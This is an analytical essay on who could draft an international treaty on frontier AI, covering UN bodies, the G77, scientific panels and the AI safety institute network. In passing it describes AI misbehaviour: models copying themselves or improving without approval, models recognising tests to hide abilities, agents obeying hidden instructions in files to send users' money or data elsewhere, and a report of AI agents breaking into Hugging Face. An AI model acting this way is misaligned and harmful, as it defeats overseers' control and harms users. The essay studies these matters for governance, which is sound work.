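The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but India and China still did not join. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. They set it at $160 million for three years and promised another $80 million if India and China joined. Both had joined by 1992.

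An AI fund would be harder to design because some kinds of access undermine the limits:

- **Model weights.** Once a government or company can download a model, nobody can take it back. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for open-source AI, which helps countries avoid dependence on one supplier. For the most dangerous models, it would also defeat the treaty.
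- **Use of a hosted model.** The developer keeps the weights and can block misuse, but it can also block the customer, as foreign users of Anthropic's best models found in June.
- **Shared computing power.** Southern campaigners have proposed a "CERN for AI", a public facility with linked research centres for developing countries, according to CADE. Inspectors could watch what ran there.

The shared facility is the most compatible with a limit on training. With 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would need about 290 days at full use to reach 10²⁶ operations, the limit in the earlier example. Researchers could do a great deal of work well below that limit, and inspectors would be watching throughout any attempt to exceed it. Somebody would still have to pay for the chips, and the United States would have to permit their export.

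A treaty would also have to compete with access that comes without limits. In New Delhi, Kratsios invited countries to build on American technology, and Chinese companies release open models that anyone can download. A treaty could add a guarantee against being cut off. The value of that guarantee depends on the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the "frontier premium". Southern governments have little reason to accept inspections for access to the best models if the gap is small. A large gap gives them a strong reason to want the guarantee, but it also gives Washington more reason to refuse it.

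Southern states also have limited bargaining power, because they give up little by promising not to train frontier models they can't train. Minerals and sites for data centres give them more leverage. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which linked AI infrastructure to its cobalt in September, could ask for a lot in return for reliable supplies, but most of the G77 has nothing comparable to offer.

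### Can a divided group hold the pen?

One objection to the G77 as a drafter is that its members want incompatible things. They include Nigeria and Kenya, India and Pakistan, and Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica. The G77 also issues its statements jointly with China, so American officials would probably treat its draft as partly Chinese. A text that all these governments could accept might contain no more about frontier models than the New Delhi Declaration did.

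Supporters can reply that a divided bloc doesn't need to draft as one. In 1994 Trinidad and Tobago, on behalf of an alliance of small island states, submitted the first draft of a climate protocol. It would have required industrial countries to cut emissions by 20% by 2005. Oil exporters that belonged to the G77 alongside the islands opposed it, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set much weaker targets, but the draft had given negotiators a specific number to consider. A few Southern states that want AI limits could likewise draft them, while the whole G77 drafts the articles on money and access, where its members agree.

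Global South states seem able to draft a treaty, but that doesn't make the major powers accept it. Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa were among the leading sponsors of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and a Costa Rican ambassador presided over the talks. The treaty passed with 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. For frontier AI, these states may have more influence by pursuing the South Centre's request that developing countries help set safety approaches and evaluation methods. Their experts would then be present when others draft the limits.

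## United Nations bodies and the power to give a mandate

Developing countries hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one. The Assembly is also the only body where nearly all governments can jointly authorise treaty talks. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at its annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the Assembly has not given anyone a mandate to negotiate on frontier AI.

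### How the Assembly opens treaty talks

A government that wanted a treaty would circulate a draft resolution creating a negotiating committee and setting its subject, schedule and voting rules. Most resolutions pass by a simple majority of the states that vote yes or no, and abstentions don't count. The UN Charter requires two thirds for some important questions, including recommendations on maintaining peace and security. Opponents could argue that a limit on dangerous AI is one of these important questions.

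Whether opening treaty talks requires a simple majority or a two-thirds majority could decide the outcome. Russia's resolution on AI governance won 79 votes to 57 in committee in November 2026, or 58% of the votes cast. The same result would be enough to open talks under a simple-majority rule, but a two-thirds rule would require 91 of the 136 votes.

In December 2019, the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian proposal to create a committee to write a treaty on cybercrime. The United States and the EU's members voted against it because they already had a cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention. They still took part in the talks, presumably to influence the text rather than leave it to Russia. The Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024, but the United States did not sign it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

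A government can also refuse to take part. In February 2025 American diplomats walked out of a committee that the General Assembly had created to write a tax convention, and the other states carried on without them. A tax convention can still be useful to the countries that join it, but a limit on frontier training would need the United States to join, and the Assembly cannot force it to.

The Security Council can bind states without their consent. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 ordered every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council adopted it seven months after President George W. Bush proposed the idea, and no state had to ratify it. A similar resolution could order every state to outlaw the use of AI to design a biological weapon.

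France seems to have had the Security Council's powers in mind when it convened the Council's first meeting specifically on frontier AI safety, on 23 September 2026. It argued that AI makes dangerous biological and chemical expertise easier to get, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. But each of the five permanent members, including the United States, has a veto. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios of the White House told the meeting that talks between governments about AI must not become a way of governing it globally.

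### What Resolution 79/325 permits

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 with Resolution 79/325. The instructions in that resolution are very different from those in Resolution 72/249, which opened the talks on the high seas treaty in December 2017.

| | High seas talks (2017) | Global Dialogue on AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Elaborate the text of an international legally binding instrument" | "Discuss international cooperation" and share best practices |
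| Time | Four sessions of ten working days to begin with | Up to two days a year |
| Decisions | By consensus if possible, otherwise by a two-thirds vote | None at the meeting itself |
| Result | A treaty | A summary by the co-chairs |

The Dialogue is therefore not a negotiation, but delegates can discuss most of what a treaty would cover. Its seven listed subjects begin with safe, secure and trustworthy AI and include human oversight.

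The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must seek "common understandings", which could go further, but the resolution limits these to "priority areas" for AI governance. A priority area is only a topic, so an understanding that incident reporting is a priority would not oblige anyone to report an incident. It could still help a drafter, because delegations find it hard to reject words they have already accepted, and a sponsor could copy the phrase into a draft mandate.

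The resolution also does not cover military AI. This is awkward for any text on frontier models, since a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. A halt that covered only civilian projects would give governments a reason to move the work into defence ministries.

The UN discusses military AI elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the Security Council discussed military AI in September 2025, but the Assembly's event to launch the Dialogue the next day left it out. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke at separate informal exchanges on military AI, according to Fudan University (2026). A treaty covering both civilian and military projects would need a mandate that neither forum has.

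The UN Scientific Panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). That meeting is in New York next May, and it will be the last unless the Assembly decides to continue the Dialogue at the September 2027 review of UN digital policy.

### The July 2026 meeting

Attendance at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was very high for a body that had no power to make decisions. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

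The United States, which had been absent from the launch according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Washington mainly objects to global rules. In June a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A sponsor might persuade the United States to consider a text that addressed specific harms, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, and created no new authority.

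China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said the Dialogue should focus on building countries' capacity to use AI, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He also defended each country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". China maintained its position on the UN's role in September, after agreeing to a separate AI dialogue with Washington. A foreign ministry spokesman described the bilateral talks as another important pathway, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

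China gives up little by supporting the UN at the moment, since the Dialogue can't limit anyone's training runs. Neither Jia nor the spokesman asked for treaty negotiations. China's vote on a mandate that covered its own companies is much less certain.

Governments and other participants wanted different things from the Dialogue. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's view as "capacity before compliance", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript. Germany's minister wanted developers to build safety in from the start. IISD reports that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as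 his priorities.

The co-chairs' summary, published in September, lists four areas of emerging agreement, of which the one on cooperation is the most relevant to who should draft a treaty. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary says that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and calls the UN a "distinctive convening platform". This is a modest claim, because the UN would bring people together but someone else could still write the rules.

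The co-chairs also acknowledged that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. A mandate has to specify all three. A new report from the Scientific Panel will inform the second Dialogue in May 2027.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, have got further, but very slowly. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Governments first agreed to discuss the subject in November 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments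 have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

Consensus slowed the talks because any party could block a stronger mandate. The mandates grew stronger only slowly. Governments let experts "discuss" the weapons in 2013 and "explore" options in 2016, then in 2023 asked them to "formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". A single objector could also reduce the time available, as Russia did in 2018 when it cut the next year's meetings from ten days to seven.

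In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. A majority that large could have opened treaty negotiations without Russia's agreement, but the resolution asked only for informal consultations. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Guterres had repeatedly called for binding rules. Even so, most governments apparently preferred slow talks that included the main military powers to faster ones without them.

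Their patience got the United States, which had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, to accept a two-year path that left open whether the agreement would be binding. Russia, which has also resisted binding rules, did not block the decision. But both countries can still insist on a non-binding text when the experts finish.

Talks are easier to start when the mandate leaves open whether the text will be legally binding, but they are also harder to finish. A delegation might accept "must" in a guideline but demand "should" once the same sentence is going into a treaty. Governments could then reopen, at the end, wording that the experts had spent two years agreeing on.

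Talks on a general AI agreement would probably move even more slowly under the same rule. The weapons talks cover one kind of military system, while a general agreement might cover training runs, incidents, access to chips and users' rights. More governments would take part, and each could hold up a clause on one subject to win concessions on another.

The Arms Trade Treaty offers a compromise between consensus and voting. In 2009 the United States agreed to negotiate the treaty on condition that the talks ran by consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, since it had negotiated the text under the consensus rule it wanted.

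The same arrangement might suit an AI treaty, because it protects the major powers during the drafting and stops a less powerful state from blocking the text. It wouldn't help if the United States or China objected. The Assembly could still adopt the text, but a limit on frontier AI would lack one of the two countries it most needs.

### Staff, money and the next Secretary-General

The UN's specialists in the law of the sea supported the high seas treaty talks, and its crime office supported the cybercrime treaty talks. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which was set up in 2025 and has never run treaty negotiations.

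Many other UN staff work on AI, but mostly in separate projects. According to the United Nations transcript, a UNESCO official told the Dialogue that 66 UN bodies were running 623 initiatives to build countries' AI capacity, only 87 of which involved more than one body. The initiatives offer training, advice and research. They give the UN useful contacts in ministries but do little to prepare its staff to write a clause on training runs.

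The UN can't easily hire the people it lacks. The Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 to about $3.45 billion, and in January Guterres warned governments of "imminent financial collapse" because so many had not paid their dues. The United States, the largest contributor, has also withdrawn from several international bodies and cut funding for others. In Resolution 79/325, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invited donations, including from companies. Company money may be harmless when it pays for a delegate's flight to a discussion, but using it to pay staff working on a treaty to regulate those companies would be a serious conflict of interest.

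The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in Geneva, is better connected. Companies take part in its work on technical standards, and in July it launched an AI commission of about 44 members. They include presidents, prime ministers and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, according to Tanner and colleagues. But the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline.

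The ITU has also tried to influence the Dialogue's agenda. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) offers the "Ten Pillars" from the agency's own governance meeting as material for the agenda. The ITU could reasonably supply test methods for a treaty's annex, since it already works on benchmarking. Having it write the treaty itself would be riskier. In 2012 the ITU hosted a conference in Dubai to revise a telecommunications treaty. 89 states signed the revised treaty, but 55, including the United States, did not. American officials feared that the treaty would give governments more control over the internet, and they would likely have the same fear about AI.

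Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor will not be able to vote on a mandate, but can propose ideas to the states that do. Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023, and Hickok and colleagues credit its report with helping to bring about the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue.

Four candidates answered governments' questions in April. They included Rafael Grossi, who runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Michelle Bachelet, a former UN human rights chief. Grossi knows a lot about inspections, which would be valuable if states wanted an agency like his for AI. Bachelet led work on a 2021 report that recommended moratoriums on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

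The Security Council recommends one candidate for Secretary-General to the General Assembly, and any permanent member can veto the choice. The Secretary-General is therefore one of the few international officials whom both the United States and China have accepted, which should help with access to both governments. The veto also favours candidates who have avoided upsetting either government, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would upset at least one of them.

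### Is the UN the only legitimate drafter?

Diplomats at a UN Foundation meeting in February called the UN the only forum where all countries have an equal seat in discussions of AI. Scharpf uses the term "input legitimacy" for the legitimacy rules have when they come from the people they bind, and the UN has far more of it than any other forum. A small state that had no part in the Paris or Bletchley declarations can speak, propose amendments and vote at the UN.

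The UN may be the only body that can give an AI treaty near-universal approval, but it doesn't have to write the first draft. This is a weaker claim than the UN's advocates often make. The General Assembly can give legitimacy to a text that others have written, as it did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear test ban treaty.

The US government also does not accept that the UN has a right to propose AI rules for it. Because the US leads in AI, its refusal carries almost as much weight even when it is outnumbered.

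The other common claim is that the UN is too slow for AI. Its record is more mixed than that.

| Treaty | Assembly opened talks | Text adopted | Time | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | 17 months | Ratified in 1992; Trump ordered withdrawal in 2026 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | December 2009 | April 2013 | 3 years 4 months | Signed in 2013; Trump renounced the signature in 2019 |
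| Nuclear weapons ban | December 2016 | July 2017 | Under 7 months | Never joined |
| High seas treaty | December 2017 | June 2023 | 5 years 6 months | Signed in 2023, not ratified |
| Cybercrime treaty | December 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years | Did not sign at the opening |

The two fastest talks avoided the hardest disagreements. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from one, and the other produced no binding cuts in emissions. None of the five quickly produced strict limits that the United States accepted permanently. The UN can work quickly when governments want little from each other or when those that object are absent, but neither would be true of talks on a halt.

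Even the faster examples look slow compared with AI progress. Governments promised the Dialogue in September 2024. The review that will receive its common understandings comes three years later, and by then governments will at best have agreed on a list of priorities. The UN Scientific Panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months. If that rate held over those three years, the tasks would become about 35 to 500 times longer.

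A UN committee would therefore do better to draft provisions that go out of date more slowly than a limit on training runs, such as a duty to report incidents, a right to inspect, and a procedure for changing technical limits. Negotiators took a similar approach to climate change, agreeing on a general convention first and numerical targets later, though the targets took another five years.

Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised had lower expectations. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks. The participants also doubted that the Assembly would produce much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents that involve openly released models.

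A government that disagrees can propose a mandate at any session of the Assembly. The September 2027 review is the obvious occasion, because ministers will already be discussing AI and the common understandings will be recent. A sponsor would have a much better chance of avoiding another five-year negotiation if it brought a tested draft and knew which parts the United States and China could accept.

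## Scientific panels as advisers to a treaty

A sponsor who wants to bring a tested draft to the UN will need scientists. What they can contribute depends on their mandate, because stating what is known, recommending what to do and writing law are different acts, though people often run them together. Take AI models that can copy themselves:

- A statement of what is known might be, "In tests, some models can copy themselves to another computer."
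- A recommendation would be, "Governments should not let companies release such models."
- A treaty clause would be, "Each party shall prohibit the release of any model that passes the test in Annex A."

Test results are enough to support a factual statement. A recommendation also needs a judgment about how much risk to accept, and a treaty clause needs the consent of states. Three international groups of scientists work on AI risk, but none has the authority to write law.

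| Group | Who chooses the scientists | States what is known | Recommends policy | Writes law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | The Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's approval | Yes | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair's team, with advisers whom governments nominate | Yes | No | No |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers | Yes | Yes | No |

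### The UN Scientific Panel

The Panel's 40 members came from an open call in autumn 2025, which drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General picked the 40, giving "due consideration" to government nominees. Governments could therefore push for a candidate, but no government was entitled to a seat.

When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The UN reported that Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee because of his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Two Americans and two Chinese scientists are members.

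In March the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, about four months after it first met. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and said most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because if they wait for good evidence, it may arrive too late to use.

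The Panel could not say how much AI helps terrorists and other private groups to make biological weapons, although studies suggest that they need less expertise than before. It also found little evidence about which governance measures work. A drafter could propose a ban on designing pathogens with AI without an exact estimate of the risk, but would get little help from the report in choosing between licences, inspections and reporting duties.

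The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and it mostly doesn't. But its members did write that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is hard to read as anything but a recommendation, though a mild one. American officials who already think the Panel exceeds the UN's powers could quote it against the Panel.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the next in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, including China, Britain, India, Brazil and Kenya, each nominated one person to its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over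 the content, so governments could comment on drafts but not veto any of the text. China Daily notes that the experts made no specific policy recommendations.

The United States no longer backs the report. It was one of the 30 countries that nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, and it gave feedback on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to endorse the final version. Bengio confirmed the refusal, and the US government has not explained it. The report lost little expertise, since American researchers still contributed, but it is somewhat less useful in negotiations because a chair can no longer tell an American delegation that its own government endorsed the findings.

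Both bodies record disagreement without saying who disagrees. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report says that some of its experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The UN Panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Britain had asked the Panel's members to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. The chair of treaty negotiations would want to know whether the doubters are spread across countries or mostly come from one.

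The two reports also aren't independent confirmation of each other, because they share a chair, Bengio, and the Panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report. He helped write the Singapore Consensus and takes part in the Dialogues on AI Safety as well. He is about as well qualified as anyone, but a government that distrusts him has a reason to discount all four.

### A limit from the International Dialogues on AI Safety

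The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. The participants speak only for themselves and can recommend whatever they like, so they have gone much further towards treaty wording than either official body.

AI scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on five "red lines" for AI. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. One red line is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The others concern AI systems seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving developers or regulators.

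The red line on copying and improvement is short and specific, and scientists from both of the countries that matter most signed it. A treaty lawyer would still have several questions:

- **Who must obey it?** Treaties bind states, so the clause would have to require each government to control the developers on its territory.
- **What counts as improving itself?** The UN Panel reports that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code. If an engineer approves that code without reading it closely, it's unclear whether this is "explicit human approval".
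- **Does ability alone break the rule?** The words "be able to" cover a model that could copy itself but never has. Proving that a model lacks an ability is very difficult, especially if it can recognise a test.

The group seems to have noticed the last problem. In Shanghai in July 2025, it said that red lines should account for both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it. Such red lines are more sensible, but compliance with them is harder to test.

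A lawyer and an evaluator could fairly quickly turn the half of the Beijing sentence about self-copying into a clause: "Each party shall prohibit the operation of any AI system that, in the tests in Annex B, copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control." Most of the work would then be designing the tests in Annex B. The half about self-improvement would take much longer to draft, because leading companies now depend on AI to build their next models.

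### Did scientific agreement produce treaties before?

The treaties on climate change and the ozone layer are the usual precedents. Together they suggest that scientific agreement helps, but doesn't determine how strict a treaty is.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but researchers were still arguing about its cause while diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol nevertheless required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, in about a decade. By 1990 the evidence was much stronger, and the parties agreed to end their use of CFCs by 2000.

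Climate scientists became more certain over the years but got weaker limits. Their main body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published its first report in 1990. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes the IPCC's assessments as the scientific foundation of the 2015 Paris Agreement. But that agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target.

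Cost is the most likely reason countries limited CFCs more strictly than greenhouse gases. A small number of companies made CFCs, and substitutes were on the way, whereas cutting emissions affects almost every part of an economy. Frontier AI also has few producers, but as with fossil fuels, a lot of money is at stake, and nobody has a safe substitute ready to sell. More scientific agreement would therefore probably not be enough to secure a strict limit on AI training, though it might well be enough to secure a duty to report incidents.

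Scientists worked out the counting methods used under both the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but governments decided how much to allow. An annex to the Montreal Protocol gives each chemical a number for how much damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer. CFC-11 has a value of 1 and CFC-113 a value of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of CFC-113 count as 80 tonnes towards a country's limit. Under the Paris Agreement's rules, governments must use the IPCC's methods to count their emissions.

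### Independence, speed and authority

Critics doubt that the UN Panel is independent. Ukraine worried about a government's influence, but the influence of companies may be a bigger problem. Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for developing countries, wrote in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed.

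Members must disclose their interests, which helps but doesn't remove the conflict. Excluding everyone with industry ties would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. The better protection is to give experts tasks that others can check, rather than ask for general opinions that nobody can check, such as whether regulation would be premature. If a member from a chip company proposes a way to count chips, for example, a rival's engineer can run the same calculation.

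A scientific panel can advise a treaty faster than the climate precedent suggests. According to Oweke, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, partly because governments review drafts and must approve the summary line by line. The UN Panel reports every year, and its reports don't need government approval. It can also publish shorter briefs, as it did in September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Oweke warns that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, which is a real drawback when a government might cite one in a dispute.

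Even an annual report goes out of date quickly. The Panel reported a best score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2%, though that model used tools, so the two results may not be strictly comparable. A treaty should therefore draw on scientists' reports for methods rather than for the latest numbers.

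None of these groups can bargain for a state, so none can offer a concession on chips to win one on inspections. That is a reason not to put scientists in charge of the talks, but it makes them more useful as advisers, because people would soon stop believing a panel that traded its findings for votes. Since 1955 a UN committee has assessed the effects of radiation without setting limits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has used the committee's findings to shape safety standards. Velasco and colleagues argue that keeping assessment separate from standard-setting protected the committee's credibility.

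### What scientists could write

Scientists could write first drafts of a treaty's definitions, but lawyers would have to check how each definition affects the duties that use it. In its September brief, the Panel counted people as having lost control of an autonomous AI system if they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). That wording works well in a scientific report but would cause trouble in a reporting duty, because "reliably" describes a lasting condition and a government needs to know which event starts the time limit for reporting. A drafter could change it to "an event in which an AI system continues to act after its developer has tried to stop it".

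Definitions can also favour particular parties. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's definition of AI omits the people who develop and train it. That omission might be harmless in a report, but a treaty has to specify who is responsible when a system causes harm.

Scientists should work out the options for thresholds and leave the choice to governments. The Panel could tell a chair how many known models a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations would cover and what those models can do, without recommending either number.

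Technical annexes are the best fit for a scientific panel, since they cover test conditions, counting methods and review schedules, but people from rival countries still have to write them together. Suppose a treaty limits each country's stock of AI chips and an annex converts every type into a number of Nvidia H100s. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, does about 15% as many calculations per second as an H100 but moves data to and from memory about 20% faster. The annex would count 100,000 H20s as about 15,000 H100s if it used calculation speed, or about 119,000 if it used memory speed. Calculation speed matters more for training a model and memory speed often matters more for running one, so a scientist could honestly defend either method, but the choice would greatly affect how many H20s China could keep.

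The Montreal Protocol also has a good method for keeping an annex current. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and the parties can then tighten the limits on listed chemicals without a new ratification. An AI treaty would need far more frequent reviews, perhaps every six months.

The UN Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so they could ask it to help with an annex. Its mandate, however, is to synthesise existing research on non-military AI. It can compare published tests of whether models copy themselves, but it has no laboratory to run better ones.

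## The network of AI safety institutes as a drafting body

Several governments employ people who can run the laboratory tests that the UN Panel cannot. Most of these people work for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. In November 2024, the institutes of nine countries and the EU formed an international network (the Network) in San Francisco. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting every EU member, the Network covers 35 of the UN's 193 member states.

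The idea for the network of AI safety institutes came from a statement that governments signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany signed it but were not among the network's initial members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as a forum for technical expertise. The members planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and none mentions negotiating or drafting rules for states. No government has given the Network the job of writing a treaty.

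### What the new name changed

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change only to the group's "evolving priorities". The American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

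Before the change, the members had published three joint tests of AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint tests. The new name may not be the reason, since the United States had already stayed out of the third test, five months before the San Diego meeting.

The purpose of the work has also shifted. In 2024 the members wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm, and they planned shared ways of interpreting test results. Their 2026 guidance is for evaluators who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI, and it does not cover how to interpret results. This omission is probably the biggest loss for a treaty, because a test score can serve as a limit only once somebody has decided which scores are dangerous.

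Narrowing the subject may, however, have helped to keep the United States in the group, because the Trump administration rejects global rules on AI but is willing to discuss measurement.

### Three joint tests

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, on a Meta model that anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its abilities in several languages. According to the 2024 launch fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, small differences in method could affect the results. Two honest institutes could therefore disagree about whether a model had broken a treaty limit unless the treaty specified the test method in great detail.

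The second test, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and the ten languages that Singapore tested. The third, published in July 2025, was about AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, for which the members assembled 158 tasks.

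Some of the tasks were openly harmful requests. In others, the agent had a harmless job, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. An agent failed this second kind of task if it obeyed the hidden instruction or refused to do the harmless job.

The hidden-instruction tasks count a refusal as a failure. This is a sensible way to judge a product, but it would be a poor treaty limit, because a model that refused every request would fail all the tasks without endangering anyone. A drafter who borrowed the test would have to separate failures that cause harm from those that only make the model less useful.

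Seah and colleagues say they focused more on improving methods than on results. They identify the two agents in the fraud and leakage tests only as Model A and Model B. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the verdicts. Adan and colleagues report that the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If a treaty relied on automatic marking, the marking would be least accurate for speakers of languages like these.

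### The guidance of July 2026

At San Diego the members agreed on eight general points, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. For example, evaluators should have a clear objective, and others should be able to repeat their work. Five questions remained open, including what evaluators should keep secret and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France have since each published an answer to one of these questions, but the Network has not agreed to these answers.

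The members completed their first best-practice guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer marks, often with another language model as the judge. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and tests of agents. It would therefore not cover a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

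Two of the provisions would be useful to a treaty drafter:

- Evaluators should "document whether model safeguards are enabled or disabled" and justify the choice. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help.
- Full logs of a test "should be retained", and evaluators should record the version of the model and the settings they used.

Neither provision is close to an obligation that one state could hold another to. Both are addressed to evaluators, many of them private firms, and the word "should" makes them advice. An evaluator could fully comply with the first by leaving the safeguards on and writing that this is how customers will use the model, and nobody would know what the model could do if someone removed them.

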